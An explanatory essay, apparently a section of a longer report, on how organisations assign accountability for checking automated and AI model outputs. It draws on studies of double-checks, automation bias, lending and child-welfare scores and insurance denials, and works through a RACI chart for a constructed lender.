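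A more convincing favourable result comes from a Finnish hospital, where researchers observed 1,058 doses and found that the odds of an error were 56% lower when two nurses had checked. ISMP notes that this study and the trial by Douglass and colleagues both described their double-checks as independent, unlike nearly all those that Westbrook and colleagues observed. That could explain why the results differ, and it is what one would expect from the arithmetic. But this comparison is between different hospitals, and none of the studies in the review compared the error rates of independent and primed checks.

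A second check can also fail because people skip most of it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still present when the nurses double-checked, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, participants typically completed only one of the seven items on the double-check.

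Zhao and colleagues attribute skipped checks mainly to working conditions, such as interruptions, time pressure and the lack of a free second nurse. In Westbrook's study, each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. In an older trial in an Australian geriatric unit, nurses made 2.12 recorded errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without, so about 1,160 double-checks prevented one recorded error. At 6.4 minutes each, those checks would take about 124 hours. This is a rough estimate, and the real benefit may have been larger because the unit relied partly on voluntary reports.

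Both ISMP and Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend reserving independent double-checks for the highest-risk situations. This makes sense because a rushed check on every dose may be less useful than a careful check on a few. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, reports a result that seems to conflict with this advice. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year as units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double-check at all did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. It is hard to see how selective checking could cause more errors than no checking, so the units probably differed in other ways, such as how willing their staff were to report mistakes.

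### From the laboratory to a review of model outputs

None of these experiments used a real AI model. The robot in the circuit-board experiment only pretended to inspect the boards, and the other laboratory studies used simulated automation. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* that people may loaf similarly when they rely on an AI system's recommendations, but their article is conceptual and reports no experiment.

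Errors were also far more common in the laboratory than they would be in many jobs. Skitka's students faced 12 errors by the automated aid in a single session, while a loan officer might go weeks between forged payslips. Long stretches without an error would probably make people relax more. But a professional may care more about the result than a student earning course credit. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suspect laboratory experiments understate loafing, because participants assume someone is watching them.

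The pairs in the automation experiments also did the same task or worked closely on a shared one. At the insurer, JPMorgan and the two law firms, people relied on someone with a different job, whose work they could not see and often misunderstood. Loafing experiments don't test for that kind of mistake. Individual feedback would not necessarily correct it either, because someone like the associate at K&L Gates would have scored well on the cases he thought were his to check.

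An organisation can test its own second check, without waiting for better studies, by showing the second reviewer the first answer in a random half of cases and hiding it in the other half. If she disagrees with 1% of the answers she sees and 6% of those she doesn't, seeing the answer has removed most of her disagreements. Someone would need to investigate a sample of the disputed cases to find out how many of the extra disagreements identified real errors in the first answer, since a reviewer who works alone also makes mistakes. If both rates are low, the organisation still needs to plant some known errors, because two reviewers who agree may be missing the same errors.

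## Studies of reviewers who have been given the job

A reviewer who works alone can't rely on a partner to check the model's output, but she may still accept it without checking. Holding her accountable for the result is meant to prevent this. Experiments suggest that it sometimes does, depending on what she expects to be held accountable for.

### Answering for accuracy or for speed

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in another simulated flying experiment with an automated aid. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer of the events the aid failed to announce and followed fewer of its wrong directives. Expecting to answer for response time or how well they tracked a moving target did not have this effect.

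Checking a gauge takes time, so a student who is held accountable for her speed has a reason to accept what the aid shows without checking. So does a loan officer whose manager counts the files he closes each day, even if his job description makes him responsible for every decision.

The result only partly held for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Perhaps pilots who are used to being responsible for passengers' lives hardly notice an experimenter's extra demand. The experimenters did not assign the feeling of accountability, so careful pilots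 may also simply have been more likely to report it.

Accountability may help more when a decision aid is less reliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their work.

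Merely telling people they are responsible seems to have less effect. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to select job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some participants received only general information about the system, while others also read that it could make errors, or that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led people to check the AI's recommendations more, but the reminder of responsibility did not. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, although this correlation doesn't prove that the checking improved their choices.

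One possible reason is that telling someone she is responsible tells her who will be blamed for a mistake, but not that a mistake is likely. Still, a warning has limits. Students in the experiment Skitka reported to NASA estimated on average that the aid announced only 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Yet 23% of them followed all six of its wrong directives.

### Hiring and lending with a biased AI

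The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested reviewers on a task closer to office work. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each did as many sums as possible in five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. Each also received a loan that tripled in value, and could repay any amount or nothing. The researchers then used the results to build a "fair" and a "generic" AI model for hiring, and another pair for lending. The fair models used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The generic ones also used gender and nationality, and both strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

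Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The professionals were randomly assigned to work without AI, with the fair model or with the generic model, with about a third in each group. The researchers told those with the generic model that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done at the sums or how much that applicant had repaid.

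The professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the AI rated the two applicants two grades apart. Choosing at random would have given 50%. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following whichever model they had.

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. This aversion, roughly the opposite of automation bias, did not protect applicants from a discriminatory model. Professionals without AI tended to favour women over otherwise similar men. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

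A weak influence on each choice can add up to a substantial bias. In an invented example, 1,000 professionals each make 12 hiring choices between a man and a woman. Without AI, they choose the woman half the time, or 6,000 times. If a biased model lowers that to 45%, they choose the woman 5,400 times, and 600 women lose a job to a man because of the model. Each professional would choose an average of 5.4 women instead of 6, a change too small to notice in their own record but easy for a manager to see by counting all 12,000 choices.

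The bias was still much easier to find in a single case than the constructed lender's doubled risks were. The screen showed how the AI had graded each characteristic, so a professional with the generic model might see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female". The professional could have ignored those marks and compared the rest.

But it was nobody's job to do so. The professionals were told to choose applicants, and their pay rewarded performance whether or not they chose fairly. The generic models also predicted performance slightly better than the fair ones in the researchers' tests, so correcting for the bias might have cost the professionals money. The experiment shows that a warning and the freedom to disagree did not prevent discrimination, but it does not test reviewers who are assigned to find discrimination and get credit for finding it.

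The interviews support this reading. Thirteen of the professionals volunteered for interviews and group sessions, in which they repeated part of the task while thinking aloud. They saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. When their employer's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put their employer first. They also wanted clearer guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override the AI, and complained that they never found out whether the AI's decisions or their own had been right.

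Thirteen volunteers cannot represent 1,411 people, but both complaints are about something an employer can fix. A reviewer who never learns how her overrides turned out cannot tell the good ones from the bad ones. Many overrides in the experiment probably made the decision worse, since the professionals earned no more with AI than without it.

### Who can override a credit score in Germany

The professionals in that experiment had only the information the AI had, but German lenders often have more than their software does. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, studied how banks decide on consumer loans of up to about a million euros. They held a discussion with 13 experts and interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The banks' software follows rules that managers set and does not use machine learning.

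The software combines the bank's own data on the applicant with an outside credit score, usually from SCHUFA, and shows the result as a traffic light.

| Light | What normally happens | Who can depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The front-desk adviser approves the loan | Bank staff, in special circumstances |
| Yellow | A risk analyst reviews the application and decides | The analyst, who is largely free of the software's recommendation |
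| Red | The adviser rejects the application | Bank staff, in special circumstances |

Advisers can also bypass the software and process an application by hand when the software's data fields don't fit the applicant's situation. One banker described doing this for applicants on parental leave. Another described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The payment was easily enough to live on until then, but the software treated him as having no income.

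These are good examples of what a person can contribute to a single decision. The adviser met the applicant, learned something that the software had no field for, and was allowed to act on it. The analyst also considers criteria that the software doesn't. Both can make a better decision than the software without finding a fault in it.

However, people often understood the software poorly. Some advisers who used it every day called it AI, and Züger and colleagues found that even people directly involved in lending sometimes greatly overestimated its abilities. An adviser who thinks the software has learned from millions of loans may hesitate to contradict it, and might be more willing to if he knew it was applying rules written by his own managers.

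Incentives can also discourage overrides. Züger and colleagues point out that staff who fear serious consequences for a wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation. Staff have more to fear from overriding, because an adviser who overrides a red light can be blamed if the borrower defaults, while one who follows a wrong red light will probably never hear about the mistake.

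Human judgment sometimes worked against applicants. One adviser said he often heard colleagues in the credit department turn down sound customers because the bank had once had a default in the same industry. A researcher described a lender that would reject a loan because an employee had "a bad gut feeling", even though everything looked good on paper. Such a refusal would count as an override in the bank's statistics, just like the approval of the man with the severance payment.

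The study relied on interviews, so it does not show how often staff overrode the software, how often they were right to, or how long they spent on each file. The experts said that experienced staff quickly know where to look, and that speed can come from skill or habit. Several insisted that people make the final decision. They may well be right, but the 1,411 professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also made every final decision, and the generic model still changed the results.

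Züger and colleagues recommend the yellow light as a model for other fields because it sends a case to a person when the software's confidence is low. This is a sensible use of an analyst's limited time, but it helps less when the software is wrong and its confidence is high. The constructed lender's model would have shown a green light for most of the risks it underestimated, so no analyst would have seen them.

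### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

The best evidence that reviewers can correct a model's errors in real work comes from an accident. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help its child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool uses county records to predict two outcomes for each child, a placement outside the home and another report to the hotline. It shows the call worker a single score from 1 to 20, based on the highest risk among the children in the report.

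If any child's predicted risk of placement was 18 or higher, the screen showed the report as a "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the county should investigate. A worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that some of the tool's live database queries had wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history in the records could appear to have none. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close to it, but some were badly wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with what the workers saw and did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

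The workers took some account of the tool. Before it was introduced, they called for an investigation into 58% of the reports that it would have marked as mandatory. Afterwards, that share rose to 71%. The total share of reports investigated stayed at about 45%, so the workers had changed which reports they chose.

The workers did especially well when the score was too low. Of the reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Even when the displayed risk of placement was more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to send a report for investigation if it should have been marked mandatory as if it had been correctly marked mandatory.

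The investigators who then visited the families provided some independent support for these choices. Among investigated families in the same band of scores, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This is better evidence than agreement with the corrected score, because a worker's decision to investigate does not prove that a child was at risk.

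The results were weaker when the score was too high. Workers investigated 66% of all the reports that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the mistaken flags. If a fifth of the flags were mistaken (an invented share), then of every 1,000 flags the workers would have overridden 86 of the 200 mistaken ones and 254 of the 800 correct ones. Three-quarters of the overrides would have been of correct flags. Some of those were probably still good decisions, because the score measures long-term risk and the call may have given no reason to investigate. But a supervisor could not have found the fault from how often workers disagreed with the tool.

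The workers don't seem to have found the fault. They could correct its effects without knowing about it, because a worker who hears something alarming on a call and reads a long family history will want to investigate regardless of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the screen had shown the data behind each score, but that workers might then have trusted those data and stopped looking at the original records.

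De-Arteaga and colleagues also discussed with county staff why the workers did so well. The workers still had access to the call and to the county's own records, where the family history was still correct, and they had time to read those records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they could interpret the records without it. The study could not separate the effects of these advantages, and it is unclear whether workers who joined later would do as well.

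Comparing these workers with other reviewers shows how much their position helped them.

| Reviewer | Evidence besides the score | Could it reveal or correct the error? | Reason to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-welfare worker | The call and the original records | Yes, because the records were right | A child might be in danger |
| Professional using the generic AI | The characteristics that the AI had graded | Yes, because the grade for gender was on the screen | Little, because pay depended on performance |
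| Constructed lender's loan officer | The applicant's file | No | Strong, but he could not see the error |

The contrast with Skitka's students is harder to explain, because they also had accurate evidence in front of them but often ignored it. The students had to respond within seconds while steering, and the aid told them exactly what to do. A worker who sees a score of 14 still has to decide what it means for the family. The workers were also trained and dealing with real children. Any of these differences could explain the result, so a county that wanted to copy Allegheny's success would do well to match it on all of them.

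### Insurance denials signed in about a second

A qualified reviewer who has access to the file and the power to refuse might still not open the file. Cigna, a large US health insurer, uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to compare the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If they don't match under Cigna's rules, the system flags the claim and a doctor signs the denial.

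In March 2023, ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, averaging 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described approving the denials in batches of 50 without looking at patients' records.

Doctors' reviews of 300,000 denials take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each. An insurer that wanted a real review of every flagged claim would therefore need a hundred times as many doctors' hours or far fewer flagged claims, and reminding the existing doctors that they are responsible would not give them more time.

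Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx is a simple way of matching codes and not AI, that it speeds up payments to doctors for common, inexpensive procedures, and that it denies nobody care because the review takes place after the treatment. The last point is true, but a patient can still be left with the bill. An average of 1.2 seconds per case does not show how many of the denials were wrong. Software can reliably check whether two codes match. A doctor is useful for judging whether the patient needed the treatment for a reason that the codes leave out, and she cannot do that without reading the file.

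Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue, without deciding whether the denials were wrong.

California also changed its law with the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025. The act covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer cannot avoid it by arguing that its system is too simple to count as AI. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and that person must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. This is more specific than requiring a doctor's signature, and a regulator enforcing it will need evidence of what the doctor read, such as a log of which records she opened. A log can show that a doctor never opened a record and so could not have considered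 it, but the circuit-board experiment suggests that even a reviewer who looks for a long time may not look carefully.

### When overseers feel responsible

Software can also leave a reviewer with little to decide. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects her sense of responsibility. 274 people watched videos of ten flights by a delivery drone that supposedly flew itself. Something went wrong in each flight, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose what the drone should do.

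The screen always showed six actions. Some participants could choose any of them, while for others a simulated AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The AI always left the correct action available in the first nine flights. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

Participants who had only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others. They also felt that they had understood less and had done less to cause it. Participants with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly, which suggests that people can lose most of their options and still feel responsible, as long as they have a real choice left.

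All participants could also reject every available action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this is because rejecting them all would not have saved the drone. Bank staff who have a "decline" button but no time to investigate and no alternative to offer may face the same kind of choice.

Those participants had almost no influence on the flight, so their weaker sense of responsibility was fair and not a fault of theirs. The study measured how people felt after a crash that nobody could have prevented, not whether feeling responsible makes them check more carefully. Kupfer and colleagues' result suggests that reminding the participants of their responsibility would not have helped much, and blaming them for the crash would have made them moral crumple zones.

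The participants with one available action were also the most accurate in the first nine flights, because the AI had already made the right choice for them. Removing some of the wrong actions but leaving two or four available did not measurably improve decisions. Faas and colleagues therefore question whether the law should require human oversight where safety features take away overseers' responsibility and their involvement adds little. In this experiment, the AI's restrictions were always right until the last flight. With a real system, someone would first have to establish how often its restrictions are wrong.

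## How to build an accountability chart for model outputs

The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could correct faulty scores because they had accurate records, time to read them and the power to act. An accountability chart can help an organisation give its reviewers the same advantages, but only if it lists more than a name beside each task.

### One accountable person per task

Alfred Larke described a "linear responsibility chart" in a business magazine in the mid-1950s. In 1967, according to Gilmore and Nelson's *Responsibility Charting in Corrections*, Robert Melcher developed part of the process managers use to fill in the chart together. Most organisations now use a version called RACI, after its four letters. In Smith and Erwin's *Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, several people can be responsible (R) for doing a task, but only one can be accountable (A) for it, and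 that person can approve or veto the result. People who are consulted (C) give their views before the decision, and people who are informed (I) hear about it afterwards.

Allowing only one A per task addresses assumed verification. If two managers both have to approve a model, each can treat the other's approval as the real check. Gilmore and Nelson warn that when many people sign off, it may be too easy for them to shift the blame. If a row has no R, everyone waits to approve or comment on work that nobody has started. UCSF's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)*, a project office guide, therefore requires an R on every row. It discourages more than one R per row and suggests using a lower-case r in place of any additional Rs.

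A manager who fills in the chart alone records only her own beliefs about who does what. Gilmore and Nelson have everyone vote separately and anonymously on who plays which part in each decision, then discuss the differences. They describe how the Michigan Department of Corrections, where Nelson was a deputy director, did this after splitting its field services into three regions in October 1976. Nineteen managers and some central office staff voted on 35 decisions.

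Leases were one of the 35. Ten people thought the central office had to approve them, although the reorganisation had moved such decisions to the regions. Nine thought the regional administrator approved leases, and seven thought he was only consulted. Five expected the area manager to take the initiative, while ten thought he too was only consulted. After discussion they agreed that the area manager would prepare each lease, the regional administrator would approve it, and the central office would not need to know.

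The group settled all 35 decisions this way without the deputy director having to rule on any. Gilmore and Nelson report that the participants were enthusiastic, but do not say whether the department's decisions improved.

The same vote would probably have exposed the gap at the constructed lender. Its validator had tested the first version of the model and might have named the developer as the tester of the second, while the developer named her. Gilmore and Nelson also offer a code for "don't know". A blank instead means someone has no part in a decision. A row full of "don't knows" is a useful warning, and people may find it easier to admit they don't know in an anonymous vote than in a meeting.

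### The constructed lender's chart

The lender's model predicted half the true risk of default for every applicant, and nobody compared its forecasts with the results. In the chart below, A/R means that the same person does the task and is accountable for it.

| Task | Supplier | Developer | Validator | Loan officer | Output reviewer | Chief credit officer | Compliance | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
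| Test calibration before launch | C | C | A/R | | I | I | | |
| Confirm that inputs are correct | C | A/R | | r | I | | | |
| Review single files | | | | R | I | A | C | |
| Compare predicted with observed defaults | | | C | | A/R | I | | I |
| Approve supplier updates and other new versions | C | R | A | | I | I | C | |
| Verify repairs | | C | C | | A/R | I | | I |
| Stop the model | I | I | I | I | R | A | I | I |

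The validator is accountable for the calibration test because she gains nothing from an early launch. She also needs the competence and influence that banking supervisors expect for effective challenge. The chief credit officer is told the result but doesn't decide whether the model passed, because he might overrule a bad result to start lending sooner.

The developer is accountable for the inputs because he controls the data feed and can reject a faulty file before the model uses it. The loan officer helps by comparing each applicant's payslips with the income figure the model received.

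It is harder to decide who should be accountable for a single file. Smith and Erwin recommend placing accountability at the lowest feasible level, which suggests the loan officer. But they also require that accountability come with authority, and the loan officer can't decide how many files he gets each day. The chief credit officer can, so he is accountable for whether the reviews are possible, and the loan officer remains responsible for reading the files.

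The output reviewer compares forecasts with actual defaults because she neither built nor approved the model. A small lender might have to give this task to its validator, who would then be judging her own approval, but that is still far better than naming no one.

The row on updates needs to cover every new version, including those made in-house. A row limited to the supplier's updates would have missed the error in the constructed example, where the lender's own developer made the faulty second version. The validator is accountable for every new version, and her approval applies only to the version number written on it. The developer prepares evidence for her by running the old and new versions on the same applicants.

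A repaired model is also a new version, so the validator must approve it before release. The output reviewer then confirms on a set date that the original fault is gone, using the same kind of evidence that first revealed it. The developer who made the repair can explain it but can't close the case.

Stopping the model means turning away business, so the chief credit officer is accountable for that decision. He might also be reluctant to make it, so the output reviewer can pause approvals for applicants with predicted risks between 5% and 10% for ten working days without asking anyone. Nobody is marked as consulted (C) on this row, because waiting for replies would delay the pause. The chief credit officer can end it early only if he sends the auditor his reasons in writing.

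Smith and Erwin also suggest reading down each column and asking whether a role with no A or R is needed. The auditor deliberately has neither, since he would otherwise audit his own work. The supplier has no A because it cannot stop the lender's loans.

### What a cell needs besides a name

Smith and Erwin prefer roles to personal names so that a chart stays valid when staff change. But a role can be vacant, and colleagues may not notice for months. The lender should keep a dated list of who holds each role and who covers absences.

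Each A or R then needs six further entries. These are the output reviewer's for comparing predicted with observed defaults.

| Entry | Output reviewer's task |
|---|---|
| Error sought | Predicted risks that are too low or too high across many loans |
| Evidence seen | Stored predictions for each model version, and default records from collections |
| Time allowed | Two working days a month |
| Trigger | 383 or more defaults, or 277 or fewer, among 8,000 loans with 330 forecast |
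| Power to stop | A ten-day pause on approvals between 5% and 10% predicted risk |
| Record left | Both counts, the version number, any loans left out, her decision and its date |

Naming the error prevents a colleague from assuming the check covers more than it does. The loan officer's entry would list forged payslips and missing debts, so readers would see that he isn't testing the 7.5% on the screen. The entry for evidence shows whether the reviewer can do the check. If collections doesn't send her its default records, she can't make the comparison, however conscientious she is.

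The record should include the loans she left out because exclusions can make a model look better than it is. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight setups of the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into policy topics. The standard setup agreed with human coders on 69.6% of the questions. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight setups gave the same answer, agreement rose to 79.0%, although no answer had changed.

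### When the reviewer must act

If defaults are independent, the forecast of 330 has a standard deviation of 17.7. A trigger three standard deviations above the forecast is 330 + 3 × 17.7, or about 383 defaults. If the model is correct, defaults would reach that level in about two years out of a thousand.

With the doubled risk, the lender expects 660 defaults, so the trigger would almost certainly catch the error. It could also catch smaller errors. If the true risks were 16% higher than predicted, the lender would expect about 383 defaults, and the count would have roughly an even chance of reaching the trigger. The lower trigger, 277, guards against a model that overstates risk, which would lead the lender to turn away good applicants.

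At the 5% asset correlation used earlier, however, defaults would reach 383 in about three years out of ten even if the model were correct, so the trigger should only start an investigation.

A short pause is still worthwhile. The lender expects to earn $250,000 a year from applicants with predicted risks between 5% and 10%, so ten working days without them cost about $9,600 if the model is right. If every applicant's true risk is double the prediction, those loans lose $500,000 a year, and the pause saves about $19,000. On these figures, the pause is worth its cost if the reviewer thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the true risks are double.

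The trigger's more serious weakness is delay. A one-year loan approved in December may not default until the following December, so the full count for a year's approvals isn't ready until two years after the first approval. By then the lender will have approved about 8,000 more people with the same faulty model.

The reviewer can count early missed payments while waiting for the defaults to mature. Suppose the lender's past records show that half of eventual defaulters miss a payment in their first three months, compared with 2% of people who go on to repay. If the model is correct, 2,000 loans approved in one quarter should produce about 80 early missed payments, with a standard deviation of 8.7 if borrowers are independent. The three-standard-deviation trigger is then 106. If the true default risks are double the model's predictions, the expected count is about 119, and the reviewer has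 roughly a 90% chance of reaching the trigger. She would know six months after the first approval instead of two years.

Missed payments are a less precise measure of risk than defaults. When the risk doubles, missed payments rise by only about half, because some reliable borrowers also miss a payment. A faulty direct-debit system could raise them with no change in risk, and they won't include a borrower who loses his job in month eight. The reviewer still has to compare the defaults with the forecast once the defaults are known.

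### How many hours the checks need

If *N* is the number of cases, *m* the minutes each one needs and *h* the hours a reviewer can spend on cases in a year, the lender needs *N* × *m* / (60 × *h*) full-time reviewers. At 15 minutes a file, 8,000 approvals take 2,000 hours. A reviewer who reads files for six hours a day, 220 days a year, has 1,320 hours, so the lender needs about one and a half full-time posts, however many officers share the work.

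If only one post is funded, each file gets less than ten minutes. The chief credit officer must hire someone, find a safe way to send fewer files for review, or record which parts of the check the officers will skip. Otherwise the officers will decide for themselves what to skip, perhaps without telling anyone, and the chart will list checks they aren't doing.

The number of cases a person has to review can also change without warning if software selects them. Yorke tested a rule that would send an output to a reviewer if a score taken from the model was below 0.99. Depending on the setup, the rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs. If each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing the flagged cases from 10,000 outputs would take between about 23 and 1,025 hours.

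The setup that flagged the fewest answers was no safer. Its unflagged answers matched the human coders 68.7% of the time, compared with 68.5% for all its answers, so the rule removed hardly any errors. Yorke cautions that the score in this setup may be taken before the model reaches its final answer. The results also cover only one model and one task, but any trigger based on a score should name the version and settings it was tested with, and someone should track the share of cases it flags.

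### Testing the chart before relying on it

The lender can test each row by planting an error in a copy of its system, where it can't affect a real applicant.

| Task | Planted error | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Test calibration | A version that halves every prediction | The validator refuses it |
| Confirm inputs | A feed with monthly incomes labelled as annual | The developer rejects the feed |
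| Review single files | A payslip that contradicts the stated income | The loan officer queries it |
| Compare defaults | Forecasts and defaults that do not match | The reviewer orders a practice pause |
| Verify repairs | A repair that corrects only the safer loans | The reviewer keeps the case open |

The practice pause should include the software that blocks approvals. A reviewer may have formal authority to stop the model but discover that only an engineer can do it, and that the engineer is on holiday. The lender should also run a test while the usual reviewer is away.

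A few successes don't prove much. A loan officer who finds all ten planted payslips might usually catch only about three-quarters of them, because someone with that catch rate has at least a 5% chance of a perfect score. The lender learns more from a miss, because it can ask whether he lacked the evidence, the time or the skill.

Planted errors test people one task at a time. To find gaps between tasks, everyone who passes work on should also state what they did not check. At the constructed lender, honest statements about the second version would have looked something like this:

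- Supplier: "We tested the probabilities on other lenders' customers, not on yours."
- Developer: "I tested the ranking. I did not test calibration."
- Validator: "I tested version one only."
- Loan officer: "I checked the applicant's documents, not the predicted risk."

Anyone who read the four lines together would see that nobody had tested whether the second version's probabilities were right for this lender. Each person could have written their own line truthfully without knowing about the error.

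Yorke proposes a similar record for public bodies that use AI. It would name the responsible assessor, state the review rule and the triggers for further action, and list untested properties. Yorke did not test whether the record works.

Such statements can become standard disclaimers that nobody reads. To prevent this, the recipient could reply with a list of what she thinks is still unchecked and who will check it. If her list differs from the sender's, they have found a misunderstanding before it can do harm.

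### What the standards ask for

Much of this goes further than the best-known general guidance, the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from NIST, the US government's standards agency. GOVERN 3.2 of the framework calls for policies that define and differentiate people's roles in working with AI systems and overseeing them. Under GOVERN 2.3, an organisation's executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. NIST's accompanying playbook also advises organisations to document who is responsible for human oversight of systems in use.

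ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A NIST table matches GOVERN 2.3 with the standard's clauses on leadership commitment and management review, and GOVERN 3.2 with a clause on processes for responsible design and development.

The hypothetical lender could write a policy making loan officers responsible for overseeing the model and executives responsible for its risks. That would arguably satisfy the wording of both NIST provisions, but nobody would compare forecasts with defaults. The provisions give the lender a reason to draw up a chart, but it has to work out the rows itself. NIST is revising the framework, partly to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, as the White House requested in July 2025. The revision could affect GOVERN 3.1, which calls for demographically diverse teams, more than the provisions on roles.

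Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer more detail. They argue that oversight does not arise by accident, so an organisation must explicitly assign people to it and train them. They divide it into three layers:

- real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or stops single outputs
- systemic oversight, in which someone looks for problems across many outputs and can change the system
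- compliance oversight, in which someone enforces legal and contractual duties.

At the lender, these layers would roughly correspond to the loan officer, the output reviewer and the compliance staff. The lender originally had loan officers and compliance staff but no output reviewer.

Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for each layer. It covers what signals the overseer receives, how often she looks, what thresholds she uses, whether she can halt the system and how she records her reasons. They filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

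Their completed hiring example still has this kind of gap. A technician and a compliance officer can each stop the AI that scores recorded job interviews, at their own discretion. The technician watches for measures that are "critically out of bounds", but the example gives no bounds. If the scores began to favour native English speakers, each could reasonably wait for the other to act. A chart that gave one person the A for stopping the system, and set a numerical threshold for that decision, would deal with both problems.

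### Evidence that clear roles and hand-overs help

None of these guides and frameworks reports a trial in which teams with a RACI chart caught more AI errors than teams without one. The case for the chart therefore rests on the failures it is meant to prevent and on evidence from other kinds of work.

Research on role ambiguity, or uncertainty about what one's job requires, gives modest support. Tubre and Collins's (2000) meta-analysis, *Jackson and Schuler (1985) Revisited*, found a correlation of about −0.2 between role ambiguity and job performance, so differences in ambiguity account for only about 4% of the variation in performance. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who perform badly may get less guidance or feel less sure of what to do. People can also be clear about their own jobs without knowing which checks their colleagues have left out.

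*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014) is closer to the problem. It covers nine North American hospitals that introduced I-PASS, a structured method for junior doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift. The departing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarizes the case, lists what needs to be done, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The doctor taking over then repeats the main points back.

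Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%. Hand-overs did not take significantly longer. The study compared each hospital before and after the change and had no control group, so other improvements could have contributed. The hospitals also introduced training, observation and a publicity campaign along with the method, so it is unclear which part mattered most.

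Even so, I-PASS is better evidence for a hand-over statement with a reply than for a chart. A doctor repeats the plan for a patient within minutes of hearing it, whereas staff may look at a chart once a year. A lender with little time might do well to start with the statements and use them to find out which rows its chart needs.

### Three objections

Managers who have used RACI often complain about the paperwork. In blaylockadvising's *Using RACI to Clarify Authority in Organizations*, Cassie Solomon, a consultant who has taught the method, describes charts with hundreds or even thousands of lines that teams argue over for hours and then put in a drawer. She recommends about 15 lines at most, covering only decisions that cause trouble between departments. The lender's chart has seven rows, and its detailed entries matter mainly for the people who do the tasks.

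McKinsey's *The limits of RACI* (2022) advises against using RACI at all, but it also recommends clearly defined roles and giving "fewer people a vote", which is close to the rule of one A. Solomon herself doubts that one person should be accountable throughout a project, because authority may need to move as the work progresses. The lender's chart allows for this with separate rows for the validator before launch and the output reviewer afterwards.

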